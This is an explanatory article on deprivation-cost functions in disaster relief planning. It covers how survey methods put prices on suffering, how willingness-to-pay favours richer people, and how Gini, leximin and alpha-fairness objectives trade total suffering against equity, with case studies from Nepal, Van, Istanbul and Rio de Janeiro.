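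Others have simplified different parts of the problem. Chang and colleagues let demand vary over time but left out truck routes, which would have required much more computing. Moreno and colleagues calculate the cost of each possible waiting time in advance. Their program then only has to multiply the number of people with each waiting time by a fixed cost, which keeps the formula linear even though costs rise exponentially with waiting time. They still needed approximate methods to get good plans in a reasonable time. In earlier work that van Steenbergen and colleagues review, an exact algorithm failed to find the best plan for ten districts and three units of supplies per period within the time limit.

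A more precise objective may also bring little benefit in the field. In *Do Optimization Models for Humanitarian Operations Need a Paradigm Shift?*, De Vries and Van Wassenhove write that humanitarian organisations have adopted few optimisation models for planning and routing. They argue that the gains can be marginal when the planning problem is trivial, outside constraints leave little choice or information gets lost on the way, and that the costs can be substantial. Van Wassenhove also co-wrote the 2013 paper that proposed deprivation costs.

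### Should suffering have a price?

Holguín-Veras and colleagues defend social cost as a way to achieve the greatest good for the greatest number. They argue for a common scale partly because it makes decisions consistent. An agency that refuses to spend $500 on a trip has implicitly valued the suffering the trip would relieve at less than $500. If it makes such decisions one at a time, it may spend thousands of dollars on one village and refuse to spend hundreds on another in the same condition. A single curve values equal waits equally everywhere, and outsiders can examine it.

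Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions* that the usual objection to considering money when lives are in danger ignores what else the money could do. An agency that charters a helicopter to save one village an hour's wait may be unable to buy water for the next village.

They nevertheless criticize simply adding the two costs. A charity with a fixed budget may care more about a euro spent on fuel than a euro of estimated suffering, but the sum counts them equally. Small errors in the curve can also change the result. In their example, a plane carries water for 800 people and can land in city A, where 600 of them live, or city B, where the other 200 live. Trucks then take the rest of the water to the other city. This costs €560 from A and €280 from B, because the road out of A can carry only light trucks.

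With one published curve, the deprivation cost is €1,114 for landing in A and €1,377 for landing in B. The total cost is still €17 lower for B, so the plane should land there. With a curve three times as high, A is better by €509. Some published curves do differ by a factor of three.

Diehlmann and colleagues suggest rescaling both costs before adding them. They consider only plans that no other plan beats on both cost and suffering. On each measure, the best of these plans scores 0 and the worst scores 1, and the decision-maker chooses how much weight to give each measure. In the plane example, equal weights produce a tie, and tripling the curve doesn't change the result. But rescaling also discards the size of the differences between plans, so the result would still be a tie if landing in B caused €263,000 of additional suffering instead of €263.

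Suffering can also be measured without money. Diehlmann and colleagues describe deprivation level functions, which rate it on a scale from 0 to 10. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers studying power and water failures have counted the households whose outage lasts longer than they can tolerate. Measures like these may be enough to decide which village a truck should visit first. But planners can't use them to decide whether a $500 trip is worth making until someone puts a dollar value on each point on the scale or each household counted.

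One way to avoid that decision is to rank the goals. In one version of their model, Moreno and colleagues minimise deprivation cost first and consider logistics cost only afterwards. The height of the curve then doesn't matter, because multiplying every value by three leaves the order of the plans unchanged. The shape of the curve still matters, so the planner must still count one 48-hour wait as worse than 18 waits of 24 hours. Strictly applied, the ranking would also justify any expense for the slightest reduction in suffering, unless the budget is capped.

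Mays, Racadio and Gugerty (2012) object to the underlying idea of effectiveness. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, they argue that measuring effectiveness by numbers, as businesses do, has its roots in utilitarianism and involves judging an operation by its ends, regardless of the means. This objection applies to a 0-to-10 scale as much as to a price in dollars. Social cost depends on how long people go without a good and what the trucks cost, so two plans with the same waits and transport bill get the same score, even if one sends the water through a militia that humiliates the people who collect it. An agency can rule out such a plan with a constraint, but only if somebody anticipates the problem.

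## Where do the prices come from, and how reliable are they?

Researchers can't observe what people pay for water once the shops are gone, so they ask people in surveys to imagine a shortage and say what they would pay or which of several options they would choose. Economists call these stated preference methods and often use them to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air.

### Asking people to name a price

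Holguín-Veras and colleagues describe their 2016 study of drinking water as the first attempt to estimate the economic value of the suffering caused by lacking a critical supply. They used contingent valuation, a method based on what people say they would pay in a hypothetical situation. Yang and colleagues explain that respondents imagined their water supply had failed and said how much they would pay to improve the situation or buy a substitute. Holguín-Veras's team also assumed that a person would die after five days without water. An exponential curve fitted the answers best.

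A fitted curve also gives prices for waits much longer than people can easily imagine, and those prices depend heavily on the type of formula. Suppose people would pay $10 on average after 12 hours without water and $40 after 24 hours. An exponential curve, in which the price quadruples every 12 hours, and a quadratic curve, in which it grows with the square of the waiting time, fit these two answers equally well.

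| Hours without water | Exponential curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $10 | $10 |
| 24 | $40 | $40 |
| 36 | $160 | $90 |
| 48 | $640 | $160 |
| 72 | $10,240 | $360 |
| 120 | $2,621,440 | $1,000 |

Small errors in the answers grow in the same way. If people had said $35 instead of $40 for the 24-hour wait, the exponential curve would give about $788,000 at 120 hours, which is 70% less.

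More questions about longer waits would help tell the two formulas apart. Researchers studying water have not yet agreed on one. Yang and colleagues report that Macea and colleagues, using a different survey method, got the best fit from a Box-Cox model. This model raises the waiting time to a power estimated from the data, so it can produce a straight line, a quadratic curve or something in between. Whatever the power, the curve eventually rises far more slowly than an exponential one.

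### Working out prices from choices

Many people would struggle to say what a bottle of water is worth to them after two days of thirst, but they may find it easier to choose between two offers. Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues (2018) used such choices in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*. They asked people living in parts of Colombia affected by floods and earthquakes to choose between buying a 72-hour kit of basic supplies and waiting for relief workers to bring the same kit free.

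The researchers then look for the prices that would best explain the choices. They assume that each option has some value V to the respondent, and that people usually but not always choose the option with the higher value. In the common logit model, the probability that someone buys is

1 / (1 + e^(V of waiting − V of buying)).

When the two values are equal, the probability is one half, so if half the respondents would pay $60 to avoid a 24-hour wait and the other half would rather wait, avoiding the wait is worth about $60 to a typical respondent. By varying the price and the wait, researchers can plot the cost of waiting against its length. Cantillo and colleagues found that the cost rose with every hour and each hour added more than the one before.

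Li, Ahmadiani and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Deprivation Cost Functions for Power Outages During Disasters*, found the same pattern for electricity in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. They compared several models, some with an exponential formula for waiting time and some with a Box-Cox formula. They also tested whether the cost of an outage differed between income groups by adding terms that combine respondents' characteristics with the other variables. Valuations varied partly with such characteristics and partly at random. The researchers used a mixed logit model for the random part because it lets the importance of waiting vary from person to person.

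Attitudes affect the answers too. *Implications of trust, preparedness, risk perceptions, and local context on deprivation costs* (Amaya, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) estimated deprivation cost curves for water and food in Colombia and Ecuador using hybrid choice models, which include attitudes that researchers have to infer from other answers. How well people had prepared, how they saw the risks and how much they trusted relief organisations all influenced their behaviour. In both countries, people trusted community and religious groups most.

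Trust in the authorities can lower a person's price for water without reducing their suffering. A household that has stored water suffers less when the taps run dry, so its price should be lower. But someone who trusts the authorities may refuse an expensive bottle because they expect a free one soon, and they will be just as thirsty as anyone else if it doesn't come. A planner that treated their low price as a sign of less need could leave trusting communities waiting longer.

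### Can people who are not thirsty judge thirst?

Most people who answer such surveys have water at home. They may underestimate how bad a second day without it would be, because they have never been through one. They may also overestimate it, because they don't foresee that they could collect rainwater or borrow from neighbours. And they can name a generous sum because they don't have to pay it. Some of these errors raise the price and others lower it, and nobody can assume that they cancel out.

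Cantillo and colleagues reduced the problem by surveying people in disaster areas, who are more likely to know what a shortage is like. Other researchers have questioned households after real outages. In one study described by Yang and colleagues, people rated their hardship, and feelings such as helplessness and anxiety, on a five-point scale. These respondents can answer from experience, but only about waits as long as the ones they lived through, which excludes waits that would have killed them.

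People asked during a shortage would answer from experience rather than imagination, but someone desperate for water may offer everything they have. Their answer would then depend mostly on how much money they have left, and two equally desperate people could name very different prices.

### When a richer person's thirst costs more

The main objection to basing deprivation costs on willingness to pay is that it gives more weight to the suffering of richer people. What someone would pay to end their thirst depends on how bad it is and on what else they would have to give up. Suppose two people would suffer equally from a day without water, but a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer one. If the poorer person would pay $10 to avoid that day, the richer one would pay $100. A planner that used each person's own price would count the richer person's thirst ten times as much.

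On the high-priority curve from the five-point experiment, if one village's prices were twice as high as everyone else's, the planner would treat its people as if they had already waited almost six hours longer. If the prices were ten times as high, it would treat them as if they had waited about 19 hours longer.

There is empirical evidence for this concern. Amaya and colleagues found that people's socioeconomic characteristics influenced what they would pay for critical supplies. Mountain View Voice's *What would you pay for more reliable electricity* (2024) describes a study of California power shutoffs in which Brown and Muehlenbachs used home battery sales to estimate what people would pay to avoid losing electricity. The result was $4.29 per kilowatt-hour, but the buyers were largely households in the top quarter by income. Such data leave out households that cannot afford a battery,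 however much they suffer during a shutoff.

Meanwhile, poorer people often suffer more. Yang and colleagues write that after Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, low-income, younger and racial-minority residents reported significantly greater hardship from service failures. The evidence on particular groups is mixed, and a survey in Los Angeles County found no significant effect of race, gender or education. But Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers now agree that disruptions hit socially vulnerable groups disproportionately hard. Prices based on willingness to pay could therefore favour the people who need help least.

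#### Using one curve for everyone

The simplest response is to give everyone the same curve. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras did this in their model, and van Steenbergen and colleagues later reused their high-priority curve unchanged. This prevents the planner from favouring a village for its wealth, but it also ignores real differences, such as whether a family could afford to store water before the disaster.

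Income still affects the height of a common curve. If the people surveyed were poor, the whole curve may be low, and the planner will spend less on transport. If the curve were twice as high, the $500 trip that the planner left out earlier would prevent suffering worth $852 instead of $426, and the planner would send the truck. An agency that estimated a separate curve in each country might therefore pay for a trip in a rich country and refuse the same trip in a poor one.

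Amaya and colleagues advise against applying a curve from one place to another, because the curves for Colombia and Ecuador differed significantly. This advice is sound for predicting what local people would pay, but it is less clearly right for an agency that wants to treat equal suffering equally, because some of the difference between two countries may reflect how much money people have. One compromise would be to take the curve's shape from a local survey and let the agency set its height centrally.

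#### Adjusting for income

Another reply is to adjust the prices for income. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Multiplying the poorer person's $10 by ten then makes it equal to the richer person's $100.

The result depends on that assumption. If the value of a dollar falls more steeply, in proportion to income raised to the power 1.5, the multiplier is about 32, and the poorer person's thirst counts about three times as much as the richer person's. Someone has to choose the power, as with welfare weights. The agency also needs to know people's incomes, which it rarely does after a disaster.

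If their choice model includes income, researchers can make a cruder correction by calculating everyone's price at the average income. This removes the price differences between rich and poor respondents that the model captures, but it doesn't correct the level of the curve if the whole region is poor.

#### Leaving money out

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem in *Estimation of Deprivation Level Functions using a Numerical Rating Scale* by not asking about money. According to Yang and colleagues, participants imagined lacking food, medicine or a tent, and rated from 0 to 10 how much they would suffer. This gives rich and poor people the same range of answers. The scale comes from medicine, where patients use it to rate pain.

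Ratings may also be better at distinguishing mild suffering. In the Los Angeles survey, people rated their unhappiness about power and water failures on a five-level scale and also said how much they would pay to avoid them. The ratings distinguished short outages better than the payments did.

Ratings can't be compared directly with transport costs, and adding them up prevents a planner from giving extreme suffering very great weight. One person at 10 can never outweigh more than ten people at 1. On the high-priority curve, one person who waits 72 hours counts as much as 336 people who wait 24 hours each. Some people may find that excessive, but the rating scale rules it out before anyone has considered it, unless people rate a day without water at almost zero. The planner could stretch the upper end of the scale, for example by counting a 10 as a thousand points, but the ratings don't determine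 how far to stretch it. People who are used to shortages may also give lower ratings for the same thirst.

### How much the choice of curve matters

*Deprivation Cost Function Analysis Through Disaster Relief Supply Model* (2026) used a real case to compare seven published curves in the same two-stage stochastic planning model, which sets some decisions before the size of the need is known and others afterwards. Changing the curve altered the total cost of managing the inventory by up to 99.9%. At that extreme, the larger cost was about twice the smaller if the percentage is relative to the smaller cost, or about a thousand times the smaller if it is relative to the larger.

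Either difference is large, but total cost is not the best test of whether the curve matters. If the total includes deprivation cost, a curve three times as high can raise it even when the plan stays the same. The study also found that the level of service varied widely between curves, which is more worrying because an agency's choice of formula could change how much help people get.

Curves can differ in shape as well as height. Cantillo and colleagues' estimates are hard to put into a linear planning program, so modellers have used a cubic approximation of one of them. For waits of up to 72 hours, it gives the cost per person in Colombian pesos as

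22.795t³ − 906.94t² + 21,550t,

where t is the deprivation time in hours. This comes to about 310,000 pesos after 24 hours and 1.47 million after 48. A 48-hour wait therefore outweighs four 24-hour waits, while on the high-priority curve it outweighs 18. The goods are not the same, since one curve is for a kit of supplies and the other for an unspecified high-priority good. But a planner that used the Colombian curve would be much more willing to leave a few people waiting in order to reach many others.

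The approximation follows the original curve almost perfectly overall, but it can still mislead a planner. In the survey estimates, each hour of waiting costs more than the one before. In the approximation, each hour costs less than the one before until about 13 hours. Two gaps of six hours therefore cost about 203,000 pesos per person, while a single gap of 12 hours costs only 167,000, so a planner would prefer the longer gap.

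Diehlmann and colleagues argue that, in theory, every study should estimate a curve for its own good and location. They doubt this is practical because surveys take a lot of time and effort, and decision-makers may be unable or unwilling to run one after a disaster. An agency could survey high-risk areas beforehand, but it would have to guess which goods people will lack. Diehlmann and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies, most of which did not use social cost as originally defined. Some replaced deprivation cost with a simpler measure, such as the number of missing goods.

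### What does five days without water cost?

Even rounding can change a price considerably. The printed numbers in the high-priority curve, 1.50 and 0.12, differ slightly from the ones that Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras's results imply. Their totals work out at $87.05 per person for each gap of 25.71 hours and $8.77 for each gap of 9.23 hours. An exponential curve that starts at zero can match both figures only if its formula is very close to

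e^(1.5031 + 0.1172t) − e^1.5031.

| Hours without the good | Printed numbers | Numbers implied by the results | Printed price is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $75 | $70 | 7% |
| 48 | $1,418 | $1,243 | 14% |
| 72 | $25,332 | $20,770 | 22% |
| 120 | $8.04 million | $5.76 million | 40% |

The rounding hardly affects the choice between the two villages on the valley road. The small village comes first at about 9.1 hours of extra waiting time with the printed numbers and 9.3 with the implied ones. But the rounding could matter a great deal when an agency decides how much to spend on a last attempt to reach people who are close to death.

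At 120 hours, when the 2016 water study assumed that people would die, both prices are far more than almost any respondent could pay. They must therefore come from extending a curve beyond the respondents' answers, or from some other source, rather than from averaging what people said they would pay.

One possible source of the prices is the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $58 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $5.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted that figure in 2008, and the implied price of five days' deprivation is within 1% of it.

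One would expect this match if the researchers had designed the curve to reach the value of a statistical life at the moment of death. It may also be a coincidence, and the results show which numbers they used but not why they chose them. The journal accepted Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras's paper in July 2014, two years before the water survey appeared in print, so the curve may be based more on assumption than on survey answers. If they did use the value of a statistical life, the price of a death from thirst is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. That amount also depends on income, although the Department of Transportation uses the same figure for rich and poor.

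## Does minimising total suffering treat people fairly?

A steep curve makes a planner that minimises total deprivation cost strongly favour the people who have waited longest, even without a separate instruction to be fair. That is why every point in the five-point experiment got six full loads of the high-priority good when supplies were scarcest, regardless of distance. The low-priority good, whose curve rises more slowly, was also split equally. These results suggest that a planner with the right curve needs no extra rule about fairness.

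Minimising total suffering does not guarantee fairness. Gutjahr and Fischer proved that, under a fixed budget, there is no limit to how unequal the plan with the lowest total deprivation cost can be.

### Why a remote village can lose out

For example, suppose a near village and a remote one have 100 people each, and an agency can pay for faster transport to shorten either village's wait. Each hour saved costs $100 for the near village and $1,000 for the remote one. To minimise total suffering, the planner should keep moving money to the village where the next dollar relieves more of it. It should stop when cutting the wait by an hour relieves ten times as much suffering in the remote village as in the near one, because only then does a dollar do equal good in both.

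On the high-priority curve, the cost of one more hour of waiting rises tenfold every 19 hours. Shortening the wait by an hour costs ten times as much in the remote village, so the best plan makes its people wait 19 hours longer. A bigger budget shortens both waits, but the difference stays at 19 hours as long as the near village has to wait at all. More generally, if an hour's reduction costs k times as much in the remote village, its people wait ln(k)/0.12 hours longer. The table assumes that the budget is just large enough to cut the near village's wait to six hours. The curve puts the cost of a six-hour wait at $4.73 per person.

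| Price of saving an hour in the remote village, relative to the near one | Wait in the remote village | Deprivation cost per person in the remote village |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 h | $4.73 |
| 10 times | 25.2 h | $88 |
| 100 times | 44.4 h | $916 |
| 1,000 times | 63.6 h | $9,203 |

The curve protects the remote village to some extent, since a thousandfold difference in transport prices adds only 58 hours to its wait. But its people's suffering, as the curve measures it, is always at least k times that of the near village, and only geography limits how large k can be. A steeper curve would shorten the extra wait, but the remote village would still suffer more.

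### The farthest point in the 2016 experiment

The same effect appears on a smaller scale for the low-priority good in the five-point experiment. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras found that, with full truckloads, this plan had the lowest social cost:

| Point | Cost of a round trip | Deliveries in ten days | Hours without the good before each delivery | Deprivation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | $100 | 15 | 5.63 | $706 |
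| Second | $200 | 10 | 12.73 | $1,416 |
| Third | $300 | 9 | 15.00 | $1,651 |
| Fourth | $400 | 8 | 17.78 | $1,958 |
| Farthest | $500 | 7 | 21.25 | $2,384 |

People at the farthest point waited almost four times as long as those at the nearest. The plan left out an eighth trip there because it would have cost $500 and relieved only $425.70 worth of suffering. The plan was the same whether the warehouse held half, three quarters or all of what people needed, so scarcity did not cause the longer wait.

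This plan minimises social cost without a budget limit. Its trips cost $12,900, and it would also be the best plan for an agency with exactly that budget, because any plan that caused less suffering for the same money or less would have a lower social cost too. When the budget is fixed, the plan can be defended by its effect on other people. The $500 for an eighth trip to the farthest point would have to come from cutting five trips to the nearest, which relieve $709 worth of suffering.

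The defence is weaker when there is no fixed budget, because the agency then keeps the $500 and no other village necessarily benefits. People at the farthest point go without so that the agency can save money, although it might spend the savings on a later disaster.

Some would say that neither case is unfair, because the planner counts everyone's suffering equally and the remote village loses out only because helping it costs more. Others would reply that people's claim to help depends on their need, which is no smaller when they live far away. The curve cannot settle this disagreement, because it puts a price on each person's wait but does not specify how to combine the prices.

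### Four ways to build in fairness

We can compare three possible plans for the five points. All of them use full truckloads and cost no more than $12,900.

| Plan | Deliveries, nearest to farthest | Gaps in hours, nearest to farthest | Transport cost | Total deprivation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least suffering | 15, 10, 9, 8, 7 | 5.6, 12.7, 15.0, 17.8, 21.3 | $12,900 | $8,115 |
| Extra far trip | 10, 10, 9, 8, 8 | 12.7, 12.7, 15.0, 17.8, 17.8 | $12,900 | $8,399 |
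| Eight trips each | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 17.8 at every point | $12,000 | $9,791 |

#### A Gini term

Gutjahr and Fischer's remedy was to add a penalty for inequality to the objective. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution*, which Gutjahr wrote with Mostajabdaveh and Salman, uses the same kind of formula for unmet demand:

minimise μ + λΔ.

Here μ is the average deprivation cost or unmet demand per person. Δ is Gini's mean absolute difference, the average difference in that quantity between two people picked at random, and λ is the weight on inequality. The Gini coefficient is Δ/(2μ), so Δ measures the same inequality in dollars or rations instead of on a scale from 0 to 1.

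If λ is ½, the formula becomes μ + ½Δ, which equals the average cost to the worse-off person across all possible pairs of people.

#### Maximin and lexicographic maximin

Maximin ranks plans only by how the worst-off point fares, which here means minimising the longest gap. Nine deliveries to every point would cost $13,500, so no plan within the budget can bring the longest gap below 17.8 hours. Maximin therefore rules out the least-suffering plan. It ranks the other two equally because their longest gaps are equal, even though three of the five points are better off with the extra far trip and nobody is worse off.

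*A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem* (Hakimifar, Hemmelmayr and Tricoire, 2022) fixes this flaw with lexicographic maximin, or leximin. The planner sorts the results of each plan from worst to best and compares the worst results first. If they are equal, it compares the second worst, and so on until it finds a difference.

Hakimifar and colleagues planned routes for teams that assess needs after a disaster and have time to visit only some of the affected sites. They wanted the visits to cover every type of community, such as displaced people, returnees and host communities. In one of their examples, two plans have sorted coverage ratios of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.50, 0.50, 0.56, 0.56. Maximin treats these plans as equal, while leximin prefers the second because its third number is higher. But the second plan takes slightly longer, so the researchers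 keep both and let the decision-maker choose between speed and coverage.

For the five points, the plan with the extra far trip is the best of all full-truckload plans within the budget under leximin. But leximin gives the worst off absolute priority. That trip adds seven hours of waiting at the nearest point to save three and a half at the farthest, and it would still rank higher under leximin if a hundred villages had to wait seven more hours, as long as none of them became the new worst off.

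#### Alpha fairness

Alpha fairness, which ranges from the plain sum to maximin, applies to benefits, so the planner maximises

the sum of u^(1 − α) / (1 − α) over all people,

where u is each person's benefit and must be positive. When α is 1, the formula is the sum of the logarithms of u. One possible benefit is the number of hours during which people have the good. Each delivery lasts ten hours, so the least-suffering plan gives the five points 150, 100, 90, 80 and 70 hours.

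With α at 0, this plan ranks first because it provides the most hours in total. It still ranks first with α at 1, 2 or 3, but the plan with the extra far trip overtakes it at about 3.3. The mathematics gives no reason to treat 3.3 as a natural dividing line, and an agency would have trouble explaining why it had chosen 3 instead of 4. It could more easily show people the plans that each value produces.

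#### How the scores compare

Lower scores are better in every row of this table, and the averages and Gini coefficients refer to deprivation cost.

| Objective | Least suffering | Extra far trip | Eight trips each | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per person, μ | $16.23 | $16.80 | $19.58 | Least suffering |
| Longest gap (maximin) | 21.3 h | 17.8 h | 17.8 h | Tie between the last two |
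| Gini coefficient alone | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0 | Eight trips each |
| μ + ½Δ | $19.35 | $18.10 | $19.58 | Extra far trip |
| μ + 2Δ | $28.70 | $22.01 | $19.58 | Eight trips each |

The extra far trip raises total suffering by only 3.5% and reduces the Gini coefficient by 60%. Eight trips each would eliminate the remaining inequality, but total suffering would be 21% higher than in the least-suffering plan.

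Another $600 would considerably ease the conflict between fairness and minimising total suffering, because the agency could then make nine deliveries to every point. Everyone would wait 15 hours, and total suffering would be only 1.7% higher than in the least-suffering plan.

### Equality by making people worse off

The plan with eight trips each is a bad one, although it scores best in two rows of the table. Compared with the extra far trip, it makes people at the three nearest points wait longer and helps nobody. The agency saves $900 but has no use for the money within this problem. The plan scores well only because it brings everyone down to the level of the worst off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit made it a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

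An objective that contains only the Gini coefficient does not prevent levelling down. A plan that sent no trucks would get a perfect score, because everyone would suffer equally.

When truck capacity is limited, a planner that minimises only the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, can hold back aid that it could deliver. Suppose an agency has 1,000 rations and two trucks that carry 500 each. One truck's route serves 1,000 people, so it can give each of them only half a ration. The other truck's route serves 500 people, so it could give each of them a full ration, but the planner would have it deliver half rations too. The remaining 250 rations would stay in the depot, and unmet need would rise from 500 rations to 750.

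Mostajabdaveh and colleagues avoid this by keeping λ at or below ½. This works because, when λ is ½, the score is the average cost of the worse-off person in each pair of people, and making somebody worse off can never reduce that average. A smaller λ gives more weight to the overall average, which also rises whenever somebody's cost rises. Above ½, this guarantee no longer holds for large populations. A λ of 2, for example, is enough to make eight trips each the best of the three plans.

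Maximin, leximin and alpha fairness do not reward levelling down either. But maximin can score a plan the same with or without levelling down, which is a good reason to use leximin instead.

Levelling down may sometimes be justified, because the 250 rations in the depot could feed people tomorrow, or because full rations on one route could provoke anger on the other. An agency with these reasons can put them into the model directly, for example by planning for several days. A Gini penalty with a high weight would hold the rations back even if nobody needed them the next day and nobody resented the difference.

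### What should be equal?

Each of these formulas requires a choice of what to compare, such as deliveries, waits or suffering. When all deliveries are identical full truckloads and populations are equal, the points with more deliveries also have shorter waits and less suffering. The choice then makes little difference to who counts as worst off, but it can matter a great deal when loads vary in size.

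Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras let the planner choose the size of each load and gave it a quarter of the high-priority supplies needed. It sent 37 tiny deliveries to the nearest point and 13 large ones to the farthest. The results for the two points over ten days were as follows.

| Measure | Nearest point | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies received | 3,700 units | 12,635 units |
| Share of need met | 15% | 53% |
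| Total hours without supplies | 203 | 114 |
| Length of each gap | 5.3 h | 8.1 h |
| Deprivation cost per person | $149 | $100 |

The farthest point has longer gaps between deliveries, but the nearest point is worse off by every other measure and receives less than a third of the supplies. A planner that minimised the longest gap would try to send more deliveries to the farthest point, while one that equalised supplies would try to send more to the nearest.

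Supplies are probably the weakest of these measures, because people can receive less and still suffer less. This happened when the researchers let trucks carry both goods together. With full supplies, the farthest point's allocation of the low-priority good fell from 7,000 units to 2,500, but its deprivation cost for that good also fell, from $2,384 to $1,850. People there received 25 small deliveries instead of seven large ones, so they waited about 8 hours between deliveries instead of 21. The farthest point benefited without any fairness term because trucks already going there had room for a second good.

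Coverage, the share of each person's need that the agency meets, is more practical to measure than suffering because the agency can calculate it without a curve. Unlike raw quantities, it also accounts for differences in population. But like total unmet need, it doesn't reflect how long people have already waited.

Comparing deprivation cost accounts for the length of each gap, but it brings in all the uncertainty about the curve. It also adds up each person's costs over the whole plan, so one long wait can count the same as several short ones. An agency mainly worried about waits long enough to kill would do better to compare the longest gaps.

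The planner's designers must also choose whether to measure inequality between shelters or between people. Mostajabdaveh and colleagues describe three shelters with 10, 100 and 1,000 people. In one plan, the smallest shelter gets 40% of what it needs and the other two get 50%. In another, the largest shelter gets 40% and the other two get 50%. The two plans are equally unequal between shelters, but the second is ten times as unequal between people, because it gives 110,000 pairs of people different shares of what they need, compared with 11,000 in the first. The researchers compare people, which seems right for rations that individuals eat.

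### What fairness cost in three case studies

#### Nepal

Gutjahr and Fischer tested their objective on data from the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. They found that the last small reductions in average deprivation cost made no practical difference but substantially increased inequality. A planner that gave up those reductions could greatly lower the Gini coefficient. Similarly, in the five-point example, accepting 3.5% more suffering lowers the Gini coefficient by 60%.

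Even someone who cares mostly about total suffering has a good reason to include a fairness term. The prices on the curve are far too uncertain for a difference of a few percent to mean much, and a planner that pursues such a difference may make some people wait much longer without actually reducing total suffering.

The numerical solution also has a margin of error. Gutjahr and Fischer used particle swarm optimisation, a search method that isn't guaranteed to find the best plan. *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics by gradient search* (Vlcekova, 2019) solved the same Nepal problem more accurately, using a method that starts from several candidate plans and improves each one step by step.

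#### Van and Istanbul

Mostajabdaveh and colleagues used data from the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey, and predictions for Kartal, a district of Istanbul where a major earthquake is expected. They measured the price of fairness as the percentage increase in total unmet demand over the plan that minimised unmet demand alone. When travel time was not a tight constraint, they got the following averages.

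| Objective | Price of fairness | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Gini's mean absolute difference alone | 50% | Gini coefficient of zero |
| Average unmet demand plus half the mean absolute difference | 0% | Gini coefficient 34% lower than when minimising unmet demand alone |

The 50% loss comes from levelling down. The combined objective adds no unmet demand because many plans leave the same total, as with the 800 rations for two villages. Even a small weight on fairness then makes the planner choose the more equal plan.

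When the researchers limited total travel time more tightly, the price of fairness was no longer always zero. In one Kartal example, they tried ten limits. The price of fairness was zero for the four loosest and the three tightest, but 10.7%, 4.5% and 14.5% for the three in between. Very tight limits probably leave so few possible routes that the objective hardly matters. The price of fairness also depends on the weight λ, and would rise if λ were higher.

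The researchers conclude that when time limits are very loose or very tight, an agency can maximise coverage first and use fairness only to choose among the remaining plans. With moderate limits, that order could produce very unfair plans, so the agency has to weigh the two goals against each other. An agency can't always know beforehand which case it is in, so it would be safer to solve the problem both ways and compare the results.

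#### Rio de Janeiro

Alem, Caunhye and Moreno (2021), in *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics*, found a much higher price of fairness. They planned where to store supplies for floods and landslides in 13 municipalities in the mountains of Rio de Janeiro state. Their budget could meet about 30% of people's needs, and they tested each plan on 100 randomly generated disasters.

The paper compares two ways of calculating the Gini coefficient. One uses differences between pairs, as in the formula with Δ. The other uses the Lorenz curve, which ranks places from worst to best supplied and plots the cumulative share of aid they receive. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the straight line of perfect equality. Because the Lorenz version is hard to compute, the researchers also tried a faster one that ranks clusters of municipalities instead of individual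 ones.

The table compares each version with a plan that only maximised coverage. The researchers measured inequality with the Lorenz curve in every case.

| Version | Change in inequality | Change in total need met | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences | −19% | +4% | 16 seconds |
| Lorenz curve | −52% | −26% | Over an hour |
| Lorenz curve with clusters | −45% | −3% | 41 seconds |

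Coverage could rise slightly in the first row because the researchers tested the plans on different disasters from the ones they had planned for. Alem and colleagues conclude that using pairwise differences can lead to significantly less equitable decisions than using the original Gini coefficient, and the clustered version looks like an excellent compromise.

But this comparison is misleading because the two versions of the Gini coefficient measure different things. Pairwise differences and the Lorenz curve always give the same coefficient when applied to the same quantities. Here, the pairwise version compares the share of each municipality's need that has been met, while the Lorenz version compares how much each municipality contributes to the total need met, which amounts to comparing quantities of aid regardless of population.

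The difference is easy to see with 200 rations for a village of 900 and a village of 100.

| Split | Coverage in the large village | Coverage in the small village | Gini from pairwise differences | Gini from the Lorenz version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 20 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100 and 100 | 11% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |

A split that is perfectly equal under one version is unequal under the other. Under the Lorenz version, giving every person in both villages a full ration produces a Gini coefficient of 0.4, because the large village receives nine times as much as the small one. This matters for the Rio case because the municipalities had very different numbers of victims. In 2004, for example, Petrópolis had 103,372 and Macuco had 1,000.

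The coverage figures fit this explanation. With the Lorenz version, average coverage across municipalities and types of aid rose from 32% to 56%, while the total need met in the random tests fell by 26%. The planner was probably meeting more of the need in small municipalities and less in large ones. Much of the apparent loss from fairness may therefore come from treating municipalities, rather than people, as equals.

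Another weakness of the clustered version is that it put all the affected municipalities in a single cluster in five of the 18 historical scenarios used for planning. The Gini coefficient of one cluster is always zero, so in those scenarios the planner simply maximised coverage. This may partly explain why it gave up so little.

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) provides mathematical tools for estimating how much the best plan and its score can change when a modeller replaces one fairness measure with another. An agency could use them to check whether its plan depends heavily on the choice of measure. It would still have to look at who gains and loses under each one. In the example of the two villages, a Gini coefficient of zero can mean equal coverage for everyone or nine times as much for people in the smaller village.

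## How do triage rules rank people when not everyone can be helped?

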